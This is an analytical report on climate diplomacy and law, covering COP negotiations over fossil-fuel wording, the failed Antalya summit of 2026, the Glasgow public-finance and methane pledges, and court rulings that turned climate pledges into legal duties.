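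Saudi Arabia also objects to naming fuels. Its deputy environment minister, Osama Faqeeha, told Carbon Brief that "the issue is the emissions, it's not the fuel", a remark reprinted in e-mc2.gr's *‘Empty Deal’ at COP30 as Petrostates Block Progress on Fossil Fuel Phaseout*. He is right in principle, because a power station that captured all its CO2 could burn gas without warming the planet. But the IEA counted only about 50 million tonnes a year of capture capacity worldwide in early 2025, roughly 0.1% of fossil CO2 emissions. That capacity would have to grow enormously before a producer could expand on this basis and stay within the Paris goals.

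### From "phasedown" to "transitioning away" and back to silence

For almost thirty years, COP decisions avoided naming fossil fuels, the main cause of climate change. Since then, negotiators have had more late-night arguments over how to word references to these fuels than over almost anything else at the summits.

| Summit | What the cover decision or main agreement said about fossil fuels |
|---|---|
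| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | Accelerate the "phasedown" of unabated coal power and the phase-out of inefficient fossil-fuel subsidies |
| COP27, Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | Repeated the Glasgow wording |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | Called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | Did not repeat the call |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | Did not mention fossil fuels directly |
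| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | No cover decision adopted |

The Glasgow draft called for a phase-out of "unabated" coal power, meaning coal power without equipment to capture the CO2. In the closing session India, with China's support, insisted on "phase down" instead. Alok Sharma, the summit's British president, was close to tears as he apologised to the delegates. The final text mentioned oil and gas only in the clause on subsidies.

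More than 100 countries came to Dubai wanting a phase-out of all fossil fuels. The secretary general of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, urged its members to reject any text that targeted fuels instead of emissions. The compromise was "transitioning away" from fossil fuels in a "just, orderly and equitable" way, speeding up this decade and reaching net zero by 2050. The text specifies no amount of fuel and no share for any country. Countries also recognised a role for "transitional fuels", which most readers took to mean gas. Almost any producer can therefore claim to be complying, including one that plans to increase oil production until 2040.

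Supporters of the Dubai text therefore asked for a roadmap for how and when countries would carry it out. Michigan Public (2025) reported that by the middle of COP30, more than 80 governments, including the oil producers Mexico and Brazil, were demanding one. Russia and Saudi Arabia opposed any process or timetable. According to RELX's *COP30’s Global ‘Collective Effort’*, the EU weakened the push by not making the roadmap a main aim until halfway through the summit.

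The size of the opposition is unclear. Dunne (2026), in *What is in the global ‘roadmap’ for transitioning away from fossil fuels?*, notes that an informal list named 84 countries against the roadmap, but Carbon Brief found errors in it and thinks the real number was smaller. According to Carbon Brief's *COP30*, the countries that wanted agreed wording eventually accepted an offer from the summit's Brazilian president, André Corrêa do Lago, to write a roadmap outside the UN process.

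Brazil published the roadmap shortly before COP31, three years after the Dubai summit. It asks each country to assess how dependent it is on fossil fuels and how ready it is to move away from them, then to choose suitable policies, with the work culminating by 2033. The roadmap is voluntary, and no government has to respond to it.

### The failure of the Antalya pact

COP31 was due to end on 20 November 2026 but ran two days over, making it the longest COP on record. It ended without a cover decision, the first COP to fail in this way since Copenhagen in 2009. Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun (2026) reported in *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal* that the EU and others considered the final text too weak.

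The text, which the Turkish and Australian presidency called the Antalya pact, reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and accepted that warming would soon exceed it. It aimed to raise electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035 and called for the capture of billions of tonnes of carbon, according to Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*. It did not mention fossil fuels directly, but it recalled the entire Dubai agreement, as Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026) notes, citing the Associated Press. A lawyer could therefore have argued that the Dubai call on fossil fuels still stood. But readers would have had to look up the agreement to find that call, which was a step backwards for the countries that had demanded a roadmap.

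Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours, while many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on funding, including a proposed $120 billion target for climate adaptation. It also reports that governments adopted many decisions in the closing session, contrary to common reports that the summit produced no agreement, though these decisions were fairly limited or procedural.

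Third World Network, a Malaysia-based research and advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries, blames the EU for the collapse of the Antalya pact at COP 31. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) write that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. On the Saturday night, they say, European ministers pressured a developing country by claiming that 130 countries supported the roadmap. Negotiators from several groups then told the presidency that a formal decision should contain only what everyone accepted, which excluded Brazil's voluntary roadmap. One suggested that the presidency issue its own declaration instead. Many developing countries were ready to adopt the pact despite their complaints about it. Much of this account rests on unnamed sources, but it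 gives more detail than most about the private negotiations.

European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) gives a different account, in which a small group of oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia and including Russia, blocked any language on fossil fuels, while more than 130 parties refused a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung reply that the groups which did not support the roadmap contain more than 100 developing countries. The Convention has fewer than 200 parties, so both totals cannot be right about the same demand. They may describe different things, because a government can accept a repeat of the Dubai phrase and still reject a roadmap, or belong to a group whose official position it does not share. The firmest figure is from Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026), which counts at least 32 countries, including the EU, that rejected the final text.

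Who caused the collapse depends largely on the baseline. If it is the Dubai agreement, the oil exporters caused the collapse by refusing to repeat words they had accepted three years earlier. The EU caused it by insisting on more if the baseline is what every party will accept now. Both sides used the consensus rule to block each other. The presidency may have made things worse, since an editorial in the *Hindu*, quoted by Carbon Brief, says it began pushing for a cover text unusually early.

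Majority voting might not have saved the pact. Under the seven-eighths threshold that some reformers propose, about 25 votes against would defeat a decision, and at least 32 countries opposed this one. A stronger text might have passed if only a few oil exporters had objected, but not if even a third of the countries that Chatterjee and Kung describe had joined them.

The collapse did not change any country's legal duties. The Dubai wording still exists, and under Rule 16, unfinished items, including the programme on cutting emissions, move to the next session. The EU evidently preferred no text to one that left out fossil fuels, a choice that is easier to make when the text would not have been binding.

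### Coalitions outside the consensus

Countries that could not get the wording they wanted have started working without the others. Colombia and the Netherlands hosted the first conference on transitioning away from fossil fuels in Santa Marta, a Colombian coal port, from 24 to 29 April 2026. Ministers and envoys informally discussed the obstacles they faced. The World Resources Institute's *Roadmaps and Planning for the Transition Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026) describes three workstreams that followed, the first on national roadmaps covering both the supply of fossil fuels and the demand for them. Such roadmaps would include fossil-fuel production in national plans, which the Paris rules do not require.

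Ireland and Tuvalu will host the second conference in 2027, with events in Dublin and Tuvalu, according to The Irish Times' *Cop31* (2026). Colombia had left the coalition it helped found by the time COP31 opened, PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reports. Colombia exports coal and oil, so the coalition lost one of the members whose production mattered most. Voluntary groups are easy to start because nobody can veto them, but members can also leave easily.

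Denmark, Luxembourg, Spain and Portugal announced national roadmaps in Antalya on 17 November (Das 2026, *COP31*). Only Denmark produces much oil and gas, and it had already decided in 2020 to stop offering new licences and to end production by 2050. That decision does constrain supply, although Denmark's output was small and declining. *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance* says that the European roadmaps contain almost no new policy commitments. *Assessing National Roadmaps for Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026), the scorecard behind that judgement, sets a demanding standard because it compares the five roadmaps published since Santa Marta with the campaigners' own guidance. Its advice to judge roadmaps by their measures rather than by how many countries publish one is still sensible.

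The 35% electrification target won more support as a separate pledge, which around 80 countries signed, than it did within the pact. An electric car or heat pump usually wastes less energy than the machine it replaces, so meeting the target could reduce fuel use. But European Parliament Research points out that the pledge does not require the electricity to be clean, so a country could make progress towards the target by building coal plants.

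A bloc of 30 developing countries wants to negotiate a treaty to end the expansion of coal, oil and gas and manage a phase-out of existing production. Campaigners for the treaty hope the 2027 conference will help the bloc win a formal mandate to negotiate, and they cite court rulings that link production licences to states' climate duties. A treaty on production would close the gap in the accounting rules, because Norway's exports would count against Norway. But it would bind only the countries that ratified it, and those that stayed out could sell more fuel at a higher price.

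## Two voluntary pledges from Glasgow: fossil-fuel finance and methane

At COP26 in Glasgow in November 2021, while negotiators argued over a phrase about coal, groups of governments made pledges outside the consensus process. One group promised to stop spending public money on fossil fuels abroad, and a much larger group promised to cut methane. Neither pledge is legally binding. Signatories have largely kept the finance pledge, but methane emissions are still rising.

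### The promise to stop financing fossil fuels abroad

The signatories of the Glasgow Statement, which Britain organised, pledged to end new direct public support for "unabated" fossil-fuel projects (those without carbon capture) in other countries by the end of 2022, about thirteen months later. Global Trade Review's *Public finance institutions pledge to end fossil fuel support by end of 2022* (2021) quotes the one exception, for "limited and clearly defined circumstances" consistent with 1.5°C of warming. The signatories also promised to prioritise clean energy, without naming an amount. They later called themselves the Clean Energy Transition Partnership.

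By the end of that month, 35 countries and four public finance institutions had signed, according to Oil Change International's *CSO expectations for implementing Glasgow statement on public finance* (2021). Norway and Australia joined in late 2023, and the United States left in February 2025. Fifteen of the remaining countries are fairly poor and have little money to lend abroad, so the pledge applies mainly to about twenty rich ones.

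Most of the money comes from export credit agencies. According to IISD, governments typically own or control these agencies, which use loans and guarantees to help domestic companies sell abroad. Suppose a German company wants to sell turbines to a gas power station in West Africa, but no bank will lend the buyer the money. If the German agency guarantees the loan, a bank will probably lend, because German taxpayers would cover the loss if the buyer defaulted. Most of the rest comes from development banks, which lend to projects in poorer countries. A government has only a few such institutions and can tell them to stop this financing.

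No official body checks whether signatories keep the pledge. Jones, Urazova and colleagues (2025) do so in *Holding Course, Missing Speed*, using a database of more than 15,000 transactions compiled from annual reports, press releases and freedom-of-information requests. They work for IISD and two campaign groups that want the pledge to succeed, but outsiders can look up the individual loans. The first three rows below come from their paper. The last comes from *Export credit agencies are moving away from fossil fuels* (Bosshard, 2026), which reports the same organisations' newest count.

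| Period | Signatories' fossil-fuel finance abroad, billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| 2019–21 average | 15.7–20.7 |
| 2023 | 6.1 |
| 2024 | 4.4 |
| 2025, without the United States | 3.3 |

The starting figure is a range because Canada's agency did not disclose whether about half of its fossil-fuel finance was spent abroad or in Canada. Jones and colleagues also give the 2024 figure as $4.7 billion in their summary, but either way, spending had fallen by more than 70%. The 2025 figure is about a quarter of what the remaining members used to spend.

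The last row overstates the reduction because it leaves out the United States, which has left the group. *New Data Shows US is Worst International Public Financier of Fossil Fuels* (Fox, 2026) reports that US finance for fossil fuels abroad rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to over $8 billion in 2025, more than half of it a single $4.7 billion loan for a gas project in Mozambique. Including the United States would bring the 2025 total to more than $11 billion and cut the original group's reduction roughly in half.

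### Exceptions and backsliders

Some governments used the exception much as intended. Belgium gave $7,700 to a clean-cooking project in Ghana, and Britain guaranteed $8.5 million for dismantling oil and gas installations in Brazil. Jones and colleagues accept both, but count $10.9 billion of other finance in 2023 and 2024 as violations, none of it for coal. Italy provided about $3.7 billion of that, the United States $3.2 billion under President Joe Biden, Germany $1.5 billion and Switzerland $1.4 billion.

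Several agencies disputed what the pledge covered. The American agencies said it did not apply to them. Canada's agency lent $146 million to the pipeline company Enbridge and argued that this was not international finance, because the pipeline carried Canadian oil and gas and connected to Canadian infrastructure. Eight of Germany's twelve deals, worth over $1 billion, appear to have secured liquefied gas for German buyers after Russia invaded Ukraine. In August 2026 the German government released a draft policy that would take it further from the pledge, according to Oil Change International's *Germany Continues to Breach International Climate Pledge, Increasing Outlier Status* (2026).

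Bosshard gives totals for 2023–25 of $6 billion for Italy, $2.5 billion for Germany and $1.6 billion for Switzerland. Subtracting the earlier figures suggests that Italy and Germany together account for nearly all the signatories' remaining finance in 2025. Switzerland gave no final approvals that year, but it had several gas power stations in preparation and approved at least two of them in 2026, so a year without approvals can simply mean that projects are still pending.

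### Did other lenders fill the gap?

Other lenders, taken together, did not make up for the signatories' cuts. Oil Change International and Friends of the Earth U.S.'s *At a Crossroads* (2022) estimates that G20 governments and the large development banks provided at least $55 billion a year in fossil-fuel finance abroad in 2019–21. Fox gives at least $36.3 billion a year for 2023–25. That fall of about $19 billion is larger than the signatories' own cuts, so finance from the other lenders must have declined a little too.

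Some large lenders continued to finance fossil fuels, though. Japan provided at least $7.8 billion in the two years after the Glasgow deadline, and South Korea at least $6.3 billion. Both figures are probably too low, since their agencies disclose little. A project can also still get funding when some lenders withdraw. Bosshard notes that the British and Dutch agencies withdrew from the Mozambique gas project for which the American agency had approved $4.7 billion.

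*At a Crossroads* found that fossil-fuel finance was already 35% lower in 2019–21 than in 2016–18. The worldwide total therefore fell by about a third before Glasgow and by about a third again afterwards, with no sign of acceleration. The argument that the pledge had an effect depends on the difference between signatories, whose finance fell by more than 70%, and non-signatories, whose finance fell much less.

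### The attempt to make it a rule

Some governments also tried to bind lenders that had not signed. Since 1978 a group of mostly rich countries has limited what their export credit agencies may offer through an OECD agreement, so that they do not undercut one another. The agreement is formally voluntary, but EU law makes it binding on EU members, and the others usually comply because competitors may match any breach. In 2021 the participants agreed to stop supporting coal power stations without carbon capture. Two years later the EU, Britain and Canada proposed similar limits on oil and gas.

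The OECD talks covered about $40 billion a year in export credit support for oil and gas, according to an Oil Change International estimate in Climate Home News' *Bid to end export credit help for oil and gas fails*. Every participant had to agree, and the talks broke down in December 2024. Oil Change International's *South Korea and Turkey block landmark OECD deal* (2024) names those two countries as the only opponents. South Korea had a commercial reason to object, since its agencies finance gas and, above all, the tankers that Korean shipyards build to carry it.

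Reports conflict on the American position. The Guardian Nigeria's *Wealthy nations fail to agree curbs on fossil fuel finance* says the United States opposed the plan, but Business Recorder's *Plan to throttle foreign fossil fuel finance collapses at OECD, Bloomberg reports* (2024) lists it among the countries seeking a deal. The second version fits better with the other reports. The proposal's supporters were hurrying to reach a deal before Donald Trump took office, but they failed.

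The participants began a new round of talks in 2026. Global Trade Review's *Rearranging export finance* (2026) reports that the G7 finance ministers singled out only one subject for reform, the minerals used in batteries and electronics. An oil and gas limit now looks unlikely, because the United States would have to agree to it and its own agency is lending more. South Korea had a veto at the OECD, whereas it could ignore the Glasgow Statement but not stop others from signing it.

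### A methane target with no national shares

Methane is the main component of natural gas, and it also comes from coal mines, landfills, rice fields and the stomachs of cattle. It traps about 80 times as much heat as the same weight of CO2 over twenty years, according to IISD's *UN report calls for scaling action on methane through data-driven solutions*. It breaks down in around a decade, so cutting emissions slows warming quickly.

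The United States and the EU launched the Global Methane Pledge at Glasgow with just over 100 participants. By COP30 in 2025 it had 159 countries and the EU (D'Auria, *New report shows global progress but not enough in methane reduction*). China, India and Russia, three of the largest emitters, had not joined. The participants promised to work together to cut the world's human-caused methane emissions by at least 30% between 2020 and 2030. They did not divide the cut among themselves, so a participant whose emissions rise by 10% has not clearly broken its pledge. The global target also includes emissions from countries that did not join.

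UNEP's *Global Methane Status Report* (2025) is the main assessment. GKToday's *UNEP’s 2025 Methane Report Warns of Rising Global Emissions* gives its estimates as 352 million tonnes in 2020, rising 5% to 369 million in 2030 under existing policies. Meeting the pledge would mean cutting emissions to about 246 million. If governments carried out all their current plans, emissions would fall by 8%, according to Outlook Business' *Global Methane Progress Significant, Yet Faster Action Needed to Meet 2030 Targets*. The necessary technology is available, since UNEP thinks full use of existing measures could still deliver the 30% cut.

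The pledge may have had some effect even though total methane emissions are rising. UNEP's projection for 2030 is lower than the one made in 2021, partly because of new waste rules in Europe and North America and partly because gas markets grew more slowly than forecasters expected. The pledge might have contributed to some of those waste rules, but it almost certainly did not cause the slower growth of gas markets.

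### What satellites found

Governments have mostly calculated their methane emissions by multiplying the number of wells or cows by a standard figure for each, which misses a broken valve or a flare that has gone out. In 2022 the IEA estimated that methane emissions from the energy sector were about 70% higher than governments had reported. Satellites now detect the largest leaks from the wavelengths of sunlight that methane absorbs, and a UNEP observatory sends alerts to the governments and companies concerned.

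The observatory has identified over 14,000 plumes, according to World Trade Scanner's *U.N. Warns World Is Falling Behind on 30% Methane-Cutting Pledge by 2030*, but nearly 88% of the alerts in 2025 went unaddressed. That was an improvement on 2024, when only about 1% drew a response. Ignorance is a poor excuse for a company that has received a leak's coordinates, though it was a reasonable one when nobody could see the leaks.

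Satellites help much less with methane from agriculture, because cattle and rice fields rarely produce a plume that a satellite can pick out. Agriculture produces 42% of methane emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Global Methane Status Report warns of rising emissions*. Estimates of the world total for 2020 also differ by more than the 5% rise that UNEP projects. Better measurement can even make an honest country look worse, because its reported emissions go up when it finds leaks it had missed.

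### Why the finance pledge did better

One explanation is that the finance pledge covered money that a few public agencies control. A minister who wants to keep the pledge can rewrite an agency's policy, and campaigners can identify loans that break it. To cut methane, a minister has to change what thousands of well operators, landfill managers and farmers do, and often cannot tell how much each emits.

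A rival explanation is that only willing governments signed the finance pledge. Britain had already stopped this kind of finance in March 2021, and the European Investment Bank had decided in 2019 to stop by the end of 2021. Japan, South Korea and China, which had more to give up, did not sign. The methane pledge required so little of any one country that reluctant governments could join.

The Glasgow Statement allows a partial test, because the same governments also promised to favour clean energy. By 2024 they had cut fossil-fuel finance by more than 70% but raised clean-energy finance by only about 15%, from $21.6 billion to $24.8 billion. Willingness to sign cannot explain that difference. The clean-energy promise had no amount or deadline, which supports the idea that governments are more likely to keep promises with measurable terms. But an agency can refuse a loan on its own, whereas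 it needs a sound project and a borrower to make one. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that direct control matters than that measurable terms do.

Japan is a counterexample. In 2022 it accepted a nearly identical G7 promise, which covered the same kind of agency and lending that was just as easy to count. It then interpreted the exceptions broadly enough to keep financing gas, and became the largest such lender in the G7 over the next two years. Italy signed in Glasgow and also kept lending. Both governments approved more loans even though campaigners could report the existing ones to the nearest million dollars. Counting the loans exposed the breach but did not prevent it, and lending stopped mainly where governments were already prepared to stop it.

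Cost probably mattered as well. Even before the pledge, the signatories' finance equaled less than 2% of the $1.1 trillion the world invests in fossil fuels each year. Ending it hurt some exporters, but it did not raise heating bills or require farmers to change how they feed cattle.

Governments could still make part of the methane pledge more like the finance pledge by promising to answer every satellite alert within, say, thirty days. Each alert gives a place and a date, so progress could be measured clearly from the current response rate of about 12%. This promise would leave out most of agriculture, and an unwilling government could still decline to sign it.

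## Court rulings that turned climate pledges into legal duties

The Dutch government abandoned a non-binding emissions target in 2011, and four years later a court ordered it to make most of the cut anyway. Governments that abandon such targets usually face criticism at most.

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, wrote to the prime minister in November 2012 asking for a 40% cut in national greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2020. The government refused, and Urgenda sued. In June 2015 the District Court of The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25%, relying on the duty of care in Dutch tort law. An appeal court confirmed the order in 2018 but based it on human rights, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld it on those grounds.

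### How the Dutch judges arrived at 25%

The Dutch Supreme Court started from the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not mention the climate but protects the right to life in Article 2 and private and family life in Article 8. In cases about a landfill explosion and a mudslide, the European Court of Human Rights had held that a state must take suitable measures once it knows of a real and immediate risk to people. The Dutch judges applied the same rule to climate change, reading "immediate" to mean that the risk directly threatens people, even if the harm is decades away.

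The state argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter. The court replied that each country must do "its part", since otherwise any of them could avoid responsibility by pointing to the others. It added that every tonne avoided leaves more of the world's remaining carbon budget.

This established a duty but did not settle how large the emission cuts had to be. The judges accepted that politicians normally decide how to divide up cuts, and that targets agreed at climate summits are not binding in themselves. But they said a court could enforce a minimum if states and scientists clearly agreed on one. For this they used the European court's "common ground" method, a way of interpreting the Convention in the light of other international texts and state practice, even if the state in question has not ratified all of those texts.

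The figure came from a 2007 report by the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change. In the report's scenario with a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C, developed countries cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020. Governments referred to that scenario in Bali the same year. In Cancún in 2010, the Kyoto Protocol's members urged developed countries to raise their targets to match the range, and later summits, up to Paris in 2015, repeated the call. None of these decisions alone bound the Netherlands, but the court took them together as proof of a high degree of consensus.

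The Dutch government's own statements weakened its case. Until 2011 it had aimed for a 30% cut, and in 2009 the environment minister had told parliament that developed countries needed to cut 25–40% to keep the 2°C goal credible. The government then fell back on the EU's joint target of 20% and said it could catch up after 2020, but never explained how. Extending its own 2030 and 2050 targets backwards in a straight line implied a 28% cut by 2020.

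The court chose 25% because it was the bottom of the range. It left the choice of measures to the government and parliament, and said judges should set such a minimum only in clear-cut cases.

Applying the IPCC range to a single country is open to challenge, because the range described developed countries as a group, and the United States was not among the Kyoto members that kept endorsing it. The court answered that the climate treaties make each state responsible for its own emissions, and that the Netherlands, with high emissions per person, had given no reason why it should do less than average. Van der Schyff, in *The Urgenda Case in the Netherlands on Climate Change*, finds gaps in the legal reasoning and thinks the judges should have paid more attention to the Dutch constitution. In the United States, several courts have refused to decide such cases because they consider them political,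 according to IISD's *Netherlands Must Prevent Dangerous Climate Change, Dutch Top Court Rules*.

### What the Dutch government did

Dutch emissions in 2020 were 25.5% below the 1990 level, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (2022). The government had therefore complied with the court order, but the pandemic had cut road-traffic emissions by 15% in a year, and a warm winter had reduced heating. In NL Times' *Court-ordered climate goal reached; Coincidence due to pandemic, activists say*, Urgenda's director, Marjan Minnesma, said the target was met "not because of policy".

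Mayer (2023), in *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change*, tried to isolate the effect of the order. The government took no measures to carry it out until 2019, four years after the first judgment. It then closed the Hemweg coal plant five years early, added money to a renewable-energy subsidy and taxed imported waste. Mayer estimates that these measures cut Dutch emissions in 2020 by about 1.3 million tonnes, or 0.6% of the 1990 level, with nearly all of the cut coming from Hemweg. The plant had emitted about 2.4 million tonnes in 2019. Mayer credits the closure with avoiding only half that amount, because cheap gas halved emissions in 2020 at a similar plant that stayed open.

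Even this small cut may have brought the Netherlands into compliance. The order allowed 165.4 million tonnes of emissions, and the country reported 164.3 million. Without the three measures it would have emitted about 165.6 million, just over the limit. But Statistics Netherlands' *What is the scale of greenhouse gas emissions?* has since revised the overall 2020 reduction to 26.2%, and on that figure the country would have complied even without the measures.

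The limit also applied after 2020. On the revised figures, the cut fell to 24.9% in 2021, just short of the target, and reached 30.8% in 2022, when the country burned much less gas.

Mayer goes further and estimates that the measures slightly increased world emissions over the decade. Foreign power stations replaced Hemweg's electricity, and some British waste went to landfill instead of Dutch incinerators. This estimate leaves out the case's political effects, which are much harder to measure. Dutch parties proposed a climate law in 2016, the year after the first judgment, and parliament later passed one. The case may well have helped, but the law has not yet produced cuts on the scale it requires. *Decrease in greenhouse gas emissions levels off in 2024*, from RIVM, the institute that compiles the Dutch figures, reports a fall of 2 million tonnes that year. The 2030 target requires about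 7 million a year.

### Germany and Switzerland

In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Constitutional Court considered a complaint by young people against the 2019 climate law. The law required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 but included little detail on cuts after that. Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and the judges interpreted it in light of the Paris temperature goal, which parliament had written into the climate law. Official scientific advisers had estimated that Germany had a carbon budget of 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The law would have let the country use nearly all of it by 2030.

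The court found that the law postponed so many of the emissions cuts that later governments might have to restrict people's freedom drastically. It did not find the 2030 target itself unconstitutional, but it gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out the path after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

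Germany would probably have tightened its climate law anyway, though perhaps not so quickly, because an election was approaching and the EU was raising its own 2030 target. In 2024 parliament kept the national targets but loosened the yearly limits for individual sectors, such as transport.

The Swiss case had less effect. The KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older women, argued that heatwaves put them at particular risk. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated Article 8. Switzerland had missed its own 2020 target and had never calculated a national carbon budget. The court said states need a timetable to carbon neutrality with interim targets, but it did not set a percentage for Switzerland.

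Two months later, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough, and the government largely agreed. In March 2025, the committee of European governments that supervises the court's judgments asked for more information, particularly about the carbon budget. The committee can keep the case open and apply pressure but has no power to change Swiss law.

### What the International Court of Justice said

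The International Court of Justice (ICJ) settles disputes between states and gives UN bodies legal advice. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked it what international law requires states to do about climate change, and what follows if they fail. According to Le Moli's *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* (2026), Pacific law students started the campaign for this request, and Vanuatu led it with 132 co-sponsors. The court answered unanimously in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025).

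**The 1.5°C goal.** In the Paris Agreement, states agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* reports that the judges treated 1.5°C as the primary goal and noted that even this much warming is not safe. They relied on decisions from the Glasgow and Dubai summits, where the parties had resolved to pursue the lower figure. Under the law of treaties, a later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means counts in interpreting it, so summit decisions with little legal force of their own changed the meaning of a binding treaty.

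States choose the targets in their national climate plans (NDCs), but the court held that this freedom has limits. Each plan must go further than the last and reflect the highest ambition the state can manage. Together, the plans must be capable of meeting the 1.5°C goal. The court judged a state's efforts by a "stringent" standard of due diligence, which is stricter for countries with high past emissions and greater means. A government that does everything it reasonably can and still misses its target has not broken the law. But in the text circulated by the United Nations, the court said that adopting policies "as a mere formality" does not fulfill a state's duties under the 1992 Convention.

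This goes much further than the Paris compliance committee can, but the opinion gives no formula for a country's fair share. Current plans would lead to about 2.6°C of warming, so some must fall short, but the judges did not identify which.

The court said that a state's failure to protect the climate may be unlawful, including through fossil-fuel production, consumption, exploration licences and subsidies. This covers exported fuel, even though the exporting country's emissions total leaves out the emissions from burning it. The court did not ban new oil fields. The unlawful act is the failure to take due care, not the emissions themselves, so a claimant would have to show that approving a particular field was careless in the circumstances.

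Some of these duties do not depend on the climate treaties. Customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they must, already obliged every state to prevent significant harm to the environment. The court traced this rule to its 1949 judgment about mines in the Corfu Channel. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), the judges rejected some large emitters' argument that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their duties. A country that leaves the Paris Agreement, as the United States has, therefore still has a duty to limit climate damage.

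Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025) explain in *ICJ* that a state in breach must end the breach and may owe reparations to those it has harmed. A claimant would have to show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage. EJIL: Talk!'s *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (2026) notes that the ordinary rules of state responsibility apply, but they would be very hard to apply when dividing compensation for a flooded island among nearly 200 emitters.

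### How states and courts have used the opinion

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to welcome the opinion and call on all states to comply with it. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against (allAfrica, 2026). The United States had reportedly pressed Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution (Inside Climate News, *U.N. General Assembly Embraces Court Opinion*). Vanuatu refused, but The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026) says that pressure from large emitters weakened the text.

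The resolution could pass because the General Assembly, unlike a COP, decides by vote. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) points out that the resolution binds nobody but records what states believe the law requires. Customary law depends on both that belief and consistent state practice. The ICJ used earlier non-binding declarations as evidence of such belief when it found that states have a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. The support of 141 governments makes the resolution useful evidence too, though many of them still act inconsistently with it.

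National courts have begun to cite the opinion. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) gives the example of a ruling that the Dutch government had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights drew on the opinion in a case about Norwegian oil exploration. The judges said that before a state approves production, it must assess the emissions from burning the fuel, including abroad. They found no violation, because Norway could still make that assessment before production began. Under the ruling, a government can still approve an oil field once it has assessed these emissions.

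### Why the Shell order failed

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, tried to apply the reasoning in Urgenda to a company. In 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The order also covered emissions from Shell's customers, but required only best efforts to reduce those. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions but could not determine a percentage, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

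Both sides can therefore claim part of the result. Shell says the court rejected all the claims, while Milieudefensie (2026) says the company already has a legal duty. Without a number, that duty is very hard to enforce. Scientists broadly agreed on a 45% cut for the world as a whole, and governments had spent years endorsing a range for countries like the Netherlands, but there was no accepted figure for an oil and gas company like Shell. The judges also doubted that the climate would benefit if Shell sold less fuel and its competitors sold more.

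The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal in May 2026. A judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026). NL Times' *Netherlands* (2026) reports that Milieudefensie has filed a second suit, this one over Shell's plans to produce more gas.

### What the pledges added to existing law

In Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court said that a state that did nothing would breach the European Convention on Human Rights. The duty would therefore have existed without any climate summit, but the judges would have struggled to set a specific emissions target. The IPCC had only described a scenario with a range of emissions cuts. The court could treat the bottom of that range as a minimum because governments had repeatedly endorsed it.

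In both Germany and at the ICJ, climate pledges made an existing legal duty more specific. In Germany, the duty came from the constitution and the temperature limit from the Paris goal, which scientists converted into tonnes of emissions. The ICJ took the general duty from customary international law and the 1.5°C benchmark from summit decisions.

Pledges have had much less legal force where that underlying law is missing. In July 2025 an Australian federal judge found that the government had set several emissions targets without properly considering the best available science. He still dismissed the claim, which two Torres Strait Islanders had brought, because Australian negligence law does not let courts judge such policy decisions. Australia has no national bill of rights that the islanders could have used instead. A strong constitution can be enough without any pledge. Montana's constitution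 guarantees a clean and healthful environment, and in 2024 the state's highest court struck down a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews.

Judges could use non-binding texts on other subjects, including AI, in the same way if states repeatedly endorsed a specific standard and the court had a binding law to interpret. But governments may promise less if they know a court could hold them to it. Mayer argues that Urgenda may have hindered climate action by interfering with international negotiations. That is plausible, although governments were careful about wording long before Urgenda, as the 1992 dispute over "aim" shows.

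### The countries that courts cannot reach

Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland together emit about 2% of the world's fossil CO2. China, the United States, India and Russia emit more than half, and climate litigation has hardly constrained any of them.

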